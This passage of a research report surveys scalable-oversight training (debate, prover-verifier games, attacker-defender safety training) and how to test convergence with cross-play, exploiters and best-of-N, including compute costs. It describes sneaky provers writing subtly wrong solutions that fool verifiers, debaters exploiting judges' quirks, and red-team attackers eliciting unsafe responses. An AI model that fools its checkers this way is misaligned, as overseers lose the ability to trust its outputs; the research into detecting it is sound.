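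The judge's accuracy also rose by about 4 percentage points. The researchers then replaced the judge with GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for models trained to persuade the judge without an opponent. Changing the judge is an easy way to find out whether players have learned something generally convincing or the quirks of one judge. The published accounts of the later runs described here don't include this test for debaters at successive points in training.

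These results don't show whether debate training converges. All the compared checkpoints come from the second of two training rounds, which restarted from the same initial model as the first and used a fixed set of examples. The debaters therefore weren't adapting to each other while those checkpoints formed, so cycles were unlikely to appear. A rising rating shows that the model was still improving on this data, and Arnesen and colleagues expect further training to help.

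*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an earlier run on similar questions, with debaters initialized from Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge was trained by supervised learning on the correct answers while the debaters were trained to win its vote.

Later debaters won more often, and the judge's accuracy on held-out questions rose from 73.1% at the start to 77.7% after 50 steps. To check that the judge hadn't simply memorized facts about the stories, a second judge was trained on the questions without any arguments, and its held-out accuracy stayed at about 67%. In these results, though, stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

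Training the judge complicates every diagnostic in the earlier sections. The judge decides who wins, so a change in its weights changes the payoffs and may change the equilibrium. A debater from step 50 may beat one from step 25 under the judge from step 50 but lose under the judge from step 25. A cross-play matrix or an exploiter's score is meaningful only for a stated version of the judge. One could score the debaters with the final judge, but this would not show whether the judge had stopped changing.

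### The runs side by side

None of these five projects trained an exploiter, so none gives a lower bound on how much a new opponent could gain. The closest published experiment is Brown and colleagues' test of a deferring critic.

| Run | Players | Judge | Diagnostics used | Diagnostics missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | One Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model in both roles | Frozen | Cross-play within 5% of the run, accuracy, judge's MCC, different starting prompts | Cross-play between distant checkpoints, exploiters |
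| Concurrent project, 2026 | Qwen3-30B-A3B in both roles | Frozen | Accuracy, judge's agreement with the truth, rejections of correct solutions | Cross-play, exploiters, repeated runs |
| Guan and Hou, 2026 | Separate prover and estimator, 1 to 8 billion weights | Frozen language models as checkers | Reward, Brier score, KL divergence from the starting model | Cross-play, exploiters, a run in which the prover clearly learned |
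| Arnesen and colleagues, 2024 | Llama3-8B on both sides | Fine-tuned, then frozen | Elo from cross-play, judge accuracy, a second judge | Exploiters, cross-play between training rounds |
| *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Claude 2 on both sides | Trained alongside the debaters | Elo from cross-play, judge accuracy, a judge that saw no arguments | Exploiters, a test of whether the judge had settled |

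## What published prover-verifier training runs show

Unlike the debate teams, researchers who work on prover-verifier games have trained new opponents against their finished players since the first experiments.

### Two toy problems from 2021

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, proposed the game and tried it on two small problems. A single prover always argues for "yes", and the verifier is rewarded for giving the right answer. Both players are rewarded for the same outcome when the right answer is yes, so the game isn't zero-sum and some equilibria are better than others. In one Nash equilibrium, the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends messages that carry no information. Neither player can gain by changing alone, so NashConv is zero even though the prover doesn't help the verifier. Anil and colleagues prove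 that if the verifier commits first, before either player sees the question, every equilibrium is complete and sound.

In the simpler problem, the prover receives a bit, 0 or 1, and sends one token. It can send the token "1" only if the bit is 1, and "0" only if the bit is 0. It can send the other, neutral tokens in either case. The verifier receives only the token and has to guess the bit, while the prover's objective is always to make the verifier guess 1.

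Suppose the prover sends "1" for half of the 1-bits and a neutral token otherwise. One third of the neutral tokens then come from 1-bits, so a well-trained verifier guesses 1 a third of the time when it sees one. It always guesses 1 after the token "1", so the prover gains by sending "1" more often. Once the prover does this for 90% of the 1-bits, only 9% of neutral tokens come from 1-bits, and the verifier guesses 1 even less often after a neutral token. Anil and colleagues prove that if the verifier learns much faster than the prover, gradient descent continues in this direction until the verifier accepts only the token "1". They also prove that if the prover commits first instead, it ends up sending only neutral tokens.

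In a simulation with small neural networks, the verifier learned the right rule after about 400 iterations. Anil and colleagues did not treat its accuracy during training as proof, because a verifier can score well by recognizing a "tell", an accidental feature of the prover's messages that goes with the right answer. They froze the verifier and attacked it in two ways. First they trained the prover for another 500 steps, and then they optimized the messages directly, without a prover. The verifier made no mistakes under either attack. Another verifier, which had trained with a fully cooperative prover, accepted every false claim. (The results table labels this a precision of 0, but its caption calls the figure specificity, the share of false claims rejected. A verifier that accepts true claims can't have a precision of 0.)

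In the second problem, the verifier has to tell the colour of a small plus sign in a picture but can look at only a few patches, and the prover suggests where to look. The verifier again withstood a trained prover and scored 0.99 against directly optimized messages.

These tests show that training produced a good verifier, but not that further training would have kept it good. On the first problem, Anil and colleagues stopped training once the frozen verifier got a perfect score. On the second, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. They chose that checkpoint by its score on the same kind of attack that they report, so some of the 0.99 may be luck. They also warn that deploying such a system before it reaches an equilibrium could lead to unexpected behaviour.

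### OpenAI's rounds

Kirchner and colleagues scaled the game up to models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they trained a verifier on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, then trained a prover against that verifier. Both models restarted from the same initial weights every round, and only the verifier's data mixture changed.

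Because of the restarts, each round's prover is close to a new exploiter, and the number of steps it needs is comparable across rounds. The run can still cycle because the number of solutions per problem is fixed. Each new round leaves less room for solutions from older rounds, so a verifier could lose a defence that an earlier verifier had.

A prover-verifier training run has converged when another round would change nothing, because a new prover finds no wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. None of the patterns OpenAI reported clearly meets this standard.

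| Reward and verifier size (share of the prover's pretraining compute) | Change from round to round | Closest state |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward, from 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The sneaky prover needs more steps to succeed | Still improving |
| Correctness-gated reward, 1/1,000 | Steps to success fall from round 1 to round 3 and rise only from round 5 | Unclear, possibly cycling |
| Main reward, 1/10,000 | Training is unstable and the provers are weak | None of the five |
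| Main reward, equal compute | The verifier does not become harder to fool | Cycling or drifting |
| Verifier's score only, several sizes | The prover generally takes longer to exploit the verifier | Still improving, then beyond what the test can measure |

With the main reward, signed relative convincingness, both provers' solutions became steadily more convincing within each round. In the first few rounds, the sneaky prover's wrong solutions eventually scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones, so the verifiers from those rounds were unsound. Each new verifier took longer to fool than the last, which is progress but also means the run had not converged in those rounds.

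The sneaky prover's mistakes also became harder to spot. Early wrong solutions often contained several obvious errors, but one from round 3 has only one mistake, in arithmetic. Two flatmates have to paint 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint covers 400. The solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75.

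Kirchner and colleagues also ran a test that needs no further training. For each problem, they took n solutions from the helpful prover, half of them correct, and checked whether the verifier's top-scored solution was correct. A verifier that scored at random would pass half the time for any n. Verifiers from later rounds did better, which again suggests progress. The test doesn't measure soundness, though, because the helpful prover's wrong solutions are honest mistakes rather than attempts to fool the verifier.

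### Why the two rewards behave differently

With the main reward, the sneaky prover can get less for an unconvincing wrong solution than for a convincing right one. Suppose right solutions score 0.5 above their batch average and wrong ones 0.5 below. The sneaky prover then gets −0.5 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, so it does better by solving the problem correctly until it finds a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. This is why Kirchner and colleagues can use the point where the sneaky prover's accuracy drops below 10% to measure how long the search took.

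The correctness-gated reward penalizes the sneaky prover for every correct solution, so the prover learns to give wrong solutions almost immediately and learns to make them convincing only later. That would let the two provers settle into different styles, as Kirchner and colleagues suspect.

To test this explanation, they trained a very small model to tell the two provers' solutions apart. Its score was the chance that it ranks a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the correctness-gated reward, the provers stayed easy to separate throughout training. With the main reward, the score was close to 1 at the end of the first round but stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round.

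A score near 0.5 could mean that the sneaky prover writes wrong solutions in the helpful prover's style, which would force the verifier to check the reasoning. It could also mean that the sneaky prover has found no convincing wrong solutions and is still writing correct ones. A developer can tell which by checking how many of the sneaky prover's answers are wrong.

The dip in steps under the correctness-gated reward could come from a cycle in which later verifiers forget earlier defences, from the change in style, or from chance. A cross-play matrix of every round's stored solutions against every round's verifier would help distinguish these explanations. The comparison between rewards is also not quite fair, because Kirchner and colleagues tuned the verifier's data mixture for the main reward and reused it for the correctness-gated one.

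### Verifiers that are too small or too large

When the verifier had one ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, the solutions degenerated. One solution to a problem asking for a father's age repeats phrases about useful notation, then gives the answer as 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that such a small model may be unable to verify solutions at all. If so, no verifier of that size is both complete and sound, and even a converged run would not produce a useful one.

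When the verifier had as much compute as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They can't rule out that better settings would have helped at either extreme of relative verifier compute.

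The runs that came closest to convergence used a single prover with no assigned role, rewarded only with the verifier's score. In each round, the prover's accuracy collapsed once it learned to exploit the verifier. This generally took more steps in later rounds until, with some verifiers, accuracy held for the full 8,000 steps. Among verifiers with up to one hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones reached that point in fewer rounds. But the verifiers' resistance did not reliably extend to attacks that used the other two rewards.

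### A translator that keeps the solver's answer

Kim and Lee separate solving a problem from explaining the solution, so that learning to write checkable solutions doesn't reduce accuracy. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat as the solver and as the translator, which writes the explanation, with the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. On 1,024 test problems, the base model got 9.6% right, the trained solver 57.0% and the solver with its translator 56.9%. Their reproduction of OpenAI's method got 22.3%.

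The faithful translator kept the solver's answer on all but two of the 1,024 problems (99.8%). The difference between 57.0% and 56.9% is a single problem. The high retention rate is weak evidence about the game, because the prompt includes the solver's final answer and instructs the translator to end with it, which a model can do reliably whether or not its verifier can distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

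The 22.3% is also not directly comparable with OpenAI's results, because Kim and Lee used other models and another learning algorithm, gave the sneaky prover the correct answer and changed how the reward scales the verifier's scores. They stopped this run in round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's score within eight passes through the data. The verifier could have become sound, or the sneaky prover could have stalled. Either way, the helpful prover still got more than three quarters of the problems wrong, so the run was far from the equilibrium in Kirchner and colleagues' theorem.

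Kim and Lee ran the decoupled game for eight rounds but plotted only the first two. The sneaky translator's slower progress in round 2 shows that this attacker, starting from the same weights, had a harder time against the second verifier, but it doesn't establish a trend. If the step counts varied only by chance, round 2 would be slower than round 1 half the time, whereas five rounds would come out in increasing order once in 120 times. Two rounds also can't reveal a cycle, because a run needs at least a third round to return to where it started.

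The later rounds matter because Kim and Lee give each round's training data twice the weight of the previous round's. In round 8, the verifier gets about half of its data from the newest translators and only 0.4% from those of round 1, so it could easily lose the ability to reject the earliest attacks. Kim and Lee store the outputs of every round, so they could test for this by scoring the old outputs with the last verifier.

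Kim and Lee observe that the translations became shorter and more structured, but in their published example from round 8, the shorter version is harder to check. The problem asks how many books a librarian lends in total if she lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The faithful and sneaky translators both work out 42 and 126, but the faithful one gives the answer as 168 and the sneaky one as 126. Neither writes out the final addition, so the verifier has to do it. In the sample from round 0, the faithful translator did show this step.

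### Code with planted bugs

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) tests several games in which the prover and verifier can exchange messages. In the language-model experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Half the programs were correct, and half contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o and the verifiers GPT-4o-mini. The researchers ran eight rounds, each time retraining both models from scratch on the conversations from all earlier rounds.

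The two best games raised the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also sampled ten conversations about each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. Most of the games left fewer such programs than training the verifier alone. This measure is closer to soundness than average accuracy, but the verifier had trained with the provers in these conversations, so it doesn't show what a new attacker could do.

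Two of the set-ups, debate and the lone verifier, accepted programs less and less often. The researchers traced this to the training data, which included only conversations where the verifier reached the right verdict. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of correct programs and 10% of buggy ones. Three quarters of its right verdicts are then rejections, even though half the programs are correct, so the next verifier is trained mostly on rejections.

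If the verifier's acceptance rate levelled off in such a run, the cause would be the filter on the training data, not an equilibrium. Replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true labels, in a proportion that changed over training, greatly reduced the collapse and lowered the share of programs on which the verifier always failed. The effect on average accuracy was small and differed between games.

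Some recent projects avoid part of the convergence problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes Self-Proving Models, in which a language model learns to convince a fixed, hand-specified verifier. Only the prover learns, so the two players can't keep adapting to each other. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), one prover picks features of an input that help a classifier and another picks features that mislead it, and the classifier can refuse to answer. Since the provers choose features instead of writing text, gradients can pass through the frozen classifier to the provers, as they do in an image GAN. Developers could therefore estimate a duality gap much as GAN researchers do.

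Adversarial training of language models is also used outside oversight. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a discriminator against a language model's current policy, so that the model earns reward for resembling human demonstrations as well as for correct answers. It also describes a system that trains a problem-writer and a prover together for formal theorem proving. Convergence matters less in that system because a computer can check a formal proof exactly.

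### Attackers and defenders in safety training

In one kind of safety training, an attacker model tries to get unsafe responses and a defender model learns to avoid giving them. The defender's task resembles the verifier's because it has to resist attacks it hasn't seen. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that in a self-play run at OpenAI, later attacker checkpoints did nearly monotonically better against all defender checkpoints.

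*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared attacker and defender checkpoints from several rounds of training in a cross-play matrix. Later attackers succeeded more often against every defender, and later defenders resisted every attacker better, so both players were still improving. When the attacker and defender came from the same round, the success rate stayed between 1.56% and 3.44%, a nearly flat curve that could have been mistaken for convergence. The rates are so low that single comparisons are noisy. They would fit between 5 and 11 successes in 320 attempts.

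Yu and colleagues also define a statistic for forgetting. Take the attacks that worked on the defender at an earlier step t₀. For each attack x, let ASR(x) be the probability that the defender responds unsafely to it, measured at t₀ and again at a later step t. Then

F(t₀, t) = average over those attacks of [ASR(x) at t − ASR(x) at t₀].

A positive F means that the defender has become more vulnerable to its old attacks, and Yu and colleagues call this forgetting if F exceeds a chosen tolerance. They infer that their defender did not forget, because no attacker from an earlier round succeeded more than 1.88% of the time against a later defender. That result is reassuring, but it doesn't measure F. F is computed on a fixed list of attacks that once worked, while the matrix averages over everything an earlier attacker writes, most of which never worked.

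The statistic can miss cyclical forgetting. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time in round 1, 5% in round 3 and 60% again in round 6. The defender learned to resist the attack and then lost the defence, but F between rounds 1 and 6 is zero because the attack already worked in round 1. Subtracting the lowest success rate since round 1 from the round 6 rate would show a loss of 55 points.

The way the attacks are chosen can also hide forgetting. Suppose a defender never changes and gives an unsafe response to any given attack 20% of the time. If a developer tries each attack once, keeps those that worked and records their starting success rate as 100%, F will be about −0.8, wrongly suggesting a large improvement. The developer can get a fair starting rate by trying the chosen attacks again on the old defender.

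A falling success rate can also come from a weaker attacker. Yu and colleagues tested the attacker from a rival training method, MAGIC, against four models it had not trained with. Its average success rate rose from 33.5% before training to 43.9% after 150 steps, then fell to 14.3% after 300. Between steps 150 and 300, its success rate against its own defender also fell, from 7.7% to 3.8%. A developer who saw only the results against that defender could have concluded that the defender was becoming more robust.

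## What the diagnostics cost when the players are large language models

Few of the published runs combined cross-play with exploiters, probably in part because of the cost. A developer can estimate the cost of a diagnostic before training by counting the games it needs. A game is one complete exchange and its verdict in debate, or one solution and its score in a prover-verifier game.

Counting games is reasonable because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate text. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* therefore assumes that reinforcement learning uses only 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. Counting games leaves out gradient updates, which only some diagnostics need.

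### Counting the games

Let K be the number of checkpoints, M the number of reference opponents and N the number of games per pairing. An exploiter trains for S steps of B games each.

The figures in this table are illustrative. The training run has 4,000 steps of 1,024 games, about 4.1 million in total. The developer saves 20 checkpoints, plays 1,000 games per pairing and trains each exploiter for 1,000 steps, a quarter of the run's length.

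| Diagnostic | Games needed | Extra gradient updates? | Games in the example | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm for each role | None | No | 0 | 0% |
| Five reference opponents | K × M × N | No | 100,000 | 2% |
| Full cross-play matrix | K × K × N | No | 400,000 | 10% |
| One exploiter per player, one checkpoint | 2 × S × B | Yes | 2,048,000 | 50% |
| One exploiter per player, five checkpoints | 5 × 2 × S × B | Yes | 10,240,000 | 250% |

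The matrix formula applies to games with two roles, where checkpoint 7 answering checkpoint 12's critiques is a different match from the reverse. In a symmetric game, each pair plays once, which cuts the number of matches by more than half.

Debates with a single critique can also reuse text. The 20 answerers write 1,000 solutions each, and each of the 20 critics responds to all 20,000. This takes 420,000 texts instead of 800,000, and sharing the solutions makes the critics easier to compare.

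The duality-gap estimates from GAN research take less compute per checkpoint because they require only brief training of each copy. At 100 steps per copy, one estimate takes 5% as many games as the run, but repeating it at all 20 checkpoints takes as many games as the run.

These shares slightly understate the compute exploiters need relative to matches. If gradient updates take 30% of the run's compute, the matrix takes about 7% instead of 10%, while the exploiters still take roughly half because they need updates too. Exploiters also need more memory when the original players share one set of weights, as in the debate run of Kenton and colleagues. The exploiter has its own weights, so the developer has to hold two models in memory, although the frozen one needs no gradients.

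### The assumptions that matter most

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones determine the total:

| Change to the example | References | Matrix | Exploiters for both players at five checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 250% |
| 2,500 games per pairing | 6% | 24% | 250% |
| 40 checkpoints | 5% | 39% | 250% |
| Three exploiters per player | 2% | 10% | 750% |
| Exploiters train for 8,000 steps | 2% | 10% | 2,000% |
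| Training run ten times longer, exploiters unchanged | 0.2% | 1% | 25% |

Exploiters cost the most in every row. The fifth row uses the step limit that Kirchner and colleagues set for their attacks on verifiers. Even attacks of that length were too short to distinguish their later verifiers from one another.

In Go, successful attackers used from under 1% to 26% of the compute used to train KataGo, the program they beat, so a quarter of the original run's compute is a plausible budget. But KataGo learned Go from scratch, whereas a debater already has most of its skills when reinforcement learning starts. A new critic might therefore need a larger fraction of the debate run's compute than the Go attackers needed of KataGo's.

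The cost also depends on the result. An exploiter that reaches a clear win after 200 steps has used only 5% of the run's games, and the developer can stop there. If the exploiter keeps failing, the developer has to spend the full budget and then decide whether to extend it.

### What reinforcement learning runs cost in 2025 and 2026

These percentages can be converted into GPU-hours using published compute figures for single-player training, though a debate run would take more compute. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps to reach peak accuracy with debate than without it.

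In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps, using 100,000 GPU-hours. If a debate run took the same amount of compute, training one exploiter per player at the final checkpoint would take 50,000 GPU-hours. Repeating this at five checkpoints would take 250,000, more than half of what their entire study used.

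Most published runs are much smaller. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports training a 32-billion-parameter coding model for 4,000 steps on 256 GPUs in about 16 hours, or about 4,100 GPU-hours. Training exploiters for both players would take about 2,050 GPU-hours at one checkpoint, or about $4,100 at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. At five checkpoints, it would take about 10,200 GPU-hours, or about $20,500.

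*Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026) used 240 to 288 GPU-hours per run for models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The longest run of Khatri and colleagues used about 350 times as many on a model of similar size. The ratio is rough because the chips differ, but the length of a run can matter more than the size of the model.

Developers of the largest models publish less. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that reinforcement learning for the related model DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million, or about 20% of the cost of pretraining. Training exploiters for both players at one checkpoint would therefore add about 2% to the cost of pretraining by the first figure and 10% by the second.

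A smaller developer's figures are close to the low end. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 GPU-hours for the released model's reinforcement learning run, against about 25,000 for the main phase of continued pretraining. These figures exclude tests, discarded runs and retries. Final training runs account for a minority of developers' spending on research compute, so the cost of exploiters is smaller relative to the whole budget than to the final run.

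But reinforcement learning is taking a growing share of training compute. Khatri and colleagues report that it used more than ten times as much compute for OpenAI's o3 as for o1, and Wallace and colleagues' 2026 self-play run used compute on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 2.8 trillion weights. Testing a debater of that size with an equally large exploiter would need similar hardware again. Lambert (2026) warns in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible due to resource requirements". Outside researchers probably could not afford such a test, so the developer would have to run it or pay for it.

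### Cheaper matrices

A cross-play matrix takes less compute if each checkpoint plays only itself and its immediate neighbours. With 20 checkpoints, this reduces the pairings from 400 to 58 and the compute from 10% of the run's total to 1.4%. But it omits the comparisons between distant checkpoints, which reveal slow cycles.

Playing all pairs of eight evenly spaced checkpoints takes about the same compute, 1.6%, and covers the whole run, but it misses fast cycles. The checkpoints are a seventh of the run apart, so the matrix shows a cycle correctly only if the cycle lasts more than two sevenths of the run.

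Adaptive sampling keeps all 400 pairings but plays more games on those where the result is unclear and would affect the conclusion. Suppose the developer plays 100 games per pairing, then 2,500 more on the 60 pairings that meet both conditions. The total is 190,000 games, or 4.6% of the run. Playing 2,500 games on every pairing would take 24%.

The entries then differ in accuracy, and some of those based on only 100 games will be misleading. An evenly matched pairing has about a 5% chance of showing a win rate at least 10 points from 50% in its first 100 games. If the developer treats that result as clear and plays no more games, nobody will discover the mistake. Playing a few extra games on randomly chosen "clear" pairings would show how common such errors are.

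### Cheaper exploiters

Starting the exploiter from the current opponent saves the training steps it would need to learn to play, but the test then mostly covers strategies close to the opponent's own. It is a sensible first test because a quick success is enough to show that the opponent is exploitable.

A light adapter reduces the memory needed for training, though not the number of games per step. The adapter that Piche and colleagues trained on a 7-billion-weight model overtook a much larger opponent after about 50 steps, which would be 1.25% of the games in the example. But an adapter can learn less than the full model, so if an attack with an adapter fails, the developer should repeat it with full training before drawing conclusions.

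Better software may make this compromise less necessary. *PocketRL* (Du, 2026) cuts the memory needed to train a 7-billion-weight model by 84%, mainly by compressing the gradients and optimizer state and storing the weights in 16-bit format. A full run took less than eight hours on a single consumer graphics card and cost $4.71.

Another option is to stop the exploiter early and extrapolate its learning curve. Khatri and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to a model's score after compute C:

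score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^b)

Here R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and b sets how steeply it improves. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the second half. This method suits exploiters better than the original self-play run because an exploiter has a fixed objective, which is to beat a frozen opponent.

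The fit can still be misleading when the test is short. Suppose two exploiters both start with a 25% win rate and have b = 1. The first, against policy P, has a ceiling of 45% and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 steps. The second, against policy Q, has a ceiling of 36% and reaches its halfway point at 200 steps.

| Steps | Win rate against P | Win rate against Q |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 32% | 33% |
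| 4,000 | 41% | 35% |

After 500 steps Q looks slightly easier to exploit, but after 4,000 P is clearly easier. Khatri and colleagues found similar reversals when comparing training methods, so they fit the whole curve instead of comparing early scores. Their published tests extrapolated to two to three times the compute used for the fit, so they don't support predicting a 4,000-step result from 500 steps.

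An extrapolated win rate is only a forecast, so it doesn't give the lower bound on exploitability that a trained exploiter's measured win rate does. Extrapolation also relies on smooth progress, and some of the Go attackers did not improve smoothly.

A developer can avoid large-scale training by studying a small copy of the game. If training used as much compute as in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, one run plus ten exploiters, each trained for a quarter as long, would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. That is little enough to repeat with several random seeds, and the results could show whether the rules tend to produce cycles or how long an exploiter takes to find a planted flaw.

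A small copy cannot show whether the large run has converged, and it may behave differently in kind. Kirchner and colleagues got unreadable solutions or no gain in robustness when the verifier was too small or too large relative to the prover. When Kenton and colleagues used a fifth of the problems, the same changes appeared sooner, so a copy with less data may exploit the judge at a different point from the full run.

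### Sampling instead of training

Best-of-N sampling is the least compute-intensive way to approximate a best response, and it needs no gradient updates. A player writes N candidate texts, the judge scores each one, and the player keeps the highest-scoring text. This amounts to a new policy that favours the higher-scoring texts the original policy already writes.

We can calculate how far the new policy moves from the old one. Rank every text the original policy might write from worst to best, and let u be a text's position in this ranking, from 0 to 1. The original policy's texts are spread evenly over u. The best of N has a density of N × u^(N−1), because it is the largest of N random positions. The KL divergence between the two policies is then

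log N + (N − 1) × (average of log u) = log N − (N − 1)/N,

because the average of log u under the new density is −1/N. For N = 64, this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, the unit of divergence when logarithms are natural. A typical text chosen by best-of-64 is about 24 times as likely under the new policy as under the original one.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, and that it is accurate only when each text is very unlikely. If a policy writes one of two texts with equal probability, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however large N is. They also prove that a best-of-N text beats a fresh text from the original policy at most N/(N + 1) of the time, or 98.5% for N = 64, because the fresh text has at least a 1 in N + 1 chance of being the best of all N + 1 texts.

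In the worked example, sampling 64 critiques for each of 1,000 frozen solutions takes 1.6% of the run's games. Doing the same for the answerer, with one critique per solution, brings the total to 3%, or 16% if both are repeated at five checkpoints. Training exploiters would take 2.5 times as many games as the run itself.

The judge's randomness can make best-of-N look stronger than it is. Suppose all 64 critiques are equally good and win each judge vote half the time. With eight votes per critique, the winning critique receives about 89% of its votes on average. Choosing the critique with one set of votes and measuring it with another removes this bias. The second measurement gives a valid lower bound on the gain from a best response, just as a trained exploiter does.

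Best-of-N cannot find arguments that the critic almost never writes, because it multiplies the probability of any text by at most N. If the critic would produce a winning counterargument once in a million attempts, best-of-64 produces it at most 64 times in a million. Reinforcement learning can go further because it builds on each success. Best-of-N is also limited when the critic has collapsed to one style, since all 64 samples will be nearly alike. Sampling from an older, trusted model, as Buhl and colleagues suggest, helps with this lack of variety.

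Even so, sampling may be the more efficient way to apply moderate pressure. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, using OpenAI's benchmark results, that reinforcement learning compute has to grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from using 100 times more compute when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that the data are thin and that training has probably become more efficient since. Ord's figures also measure benchmark accuracy, so they are only loose evidence about finding attacks on a debater.

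### A debate made of samples

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment used nested best-of-N to study debate rules without training any weights. The procedure for each question was:

1. Sample 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in the longer version, 20 rebuttals to each critique.
2. Have a weaker model judge every resulting debate.
3. For each solution, calculate its average win rate if the critic always used the best of m critiques.
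4. Calculate which solution the answerer would pick as the best of n by these win rates, and how often that solution is correct.

The last two steps need no new samples. If n solutions are drawn at random with replacement from the 50, the solution ranked r from the bottom is the best of them with probability (r/50)^n − ((r − 1)/50)^n. For n = 10, the top solution has a probability of 18%, compared with 2% for n = 1.

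With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, a question with rebuttals took about 52,500 calls and cost about $500, plus about $3 for the judge. At that rate, the 28 questions in the main experiments would cost about $14,000. Without rebuttals, a question takes 2,550 calls, and each extra turn multiplies the number of calls.

Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the win rate, but it lowered accuracy on programming problems, so even ten samples were enough to exploit the judge. Adding a critic that was only prompted prevented this. Also selecting better critiques brought no clear further gain, though the experiment was too noisy to rule out a small one. It did help on five of ten programming questions, because stronger critics worked out an input on which the solution failed.

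Arcadia Alignment claims that success in a best-of-N experiment is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with the same rules. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, because best-of-N treats each question separately and so can't show a trick learned on one question spreading to the rest. Kenton and colleagues suspect that tricks against a judge spread easily.

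It is less certain that this is necessary. If the debates that win more often don't contain more correct answers, training on those wins is likely to push in the wrong direction. But training can also discover arguments that the starting model almost never writes, so a set of rules that fails with ten samples might still succeed after thousands of training steps. The poor results with frozen critics in the DeepMind study also suggest that training the critic can matter in ways this experiment didn't detect.

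A developer could apply the same method to the last checkpoint of a debate run. If the best of ten critiques still lowers the answerer's win rate by 20 points on fresh votes, the critic can still improve a lot. A gain of one or two points is harder to interpret, because choosing the best of ten lets the critic consult the judge before replying, which a trained critic can't do. Some gain could therefore remain even when further training would not help.

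### A debate small enough to play perfectly

If the game is small, the developer can compute best responses exactly. In a 2026 experiment, debaters who saw a whole picture chose 4 of its 36 squares, and a small neural network had to classify the picture from those squares. There are only 58,905 ways to choose the squares, so a program could score them all and find each debater's best move. These debaters had no weights to train, so they could not cycle or stall.

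The judge first trained on randomly chosen squares and then stayed fixed. Accuracy with a single debater fell as it searched harder for squares that swayed the judge, while accuracy with debate stayed roughly level. At full search strength, debate led by 5 to 23 percentage points across six sets of images. But averaging the judge's guesses over random squares came within 3 points of debate at its best. The opponent seems to have mainly kept the first debater from choosing misleading squares.

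The researchers also trained the judge during the debates. Because the judge changed at every step, an exact search was no longer practical, and the debaters considered at most 1,296 options per picture. In this version, debate did no better than a single debater.

Both debaters played perfectly, so the frozen-judge result reflects the rules and the judge rather than a failure to converge. A developer could use the same game to test diagnostics that need less compute, by calculating the exact gain available against a weak debater and measuring how much of it best-of-N sampling or a briefly trained exploiter achieves.
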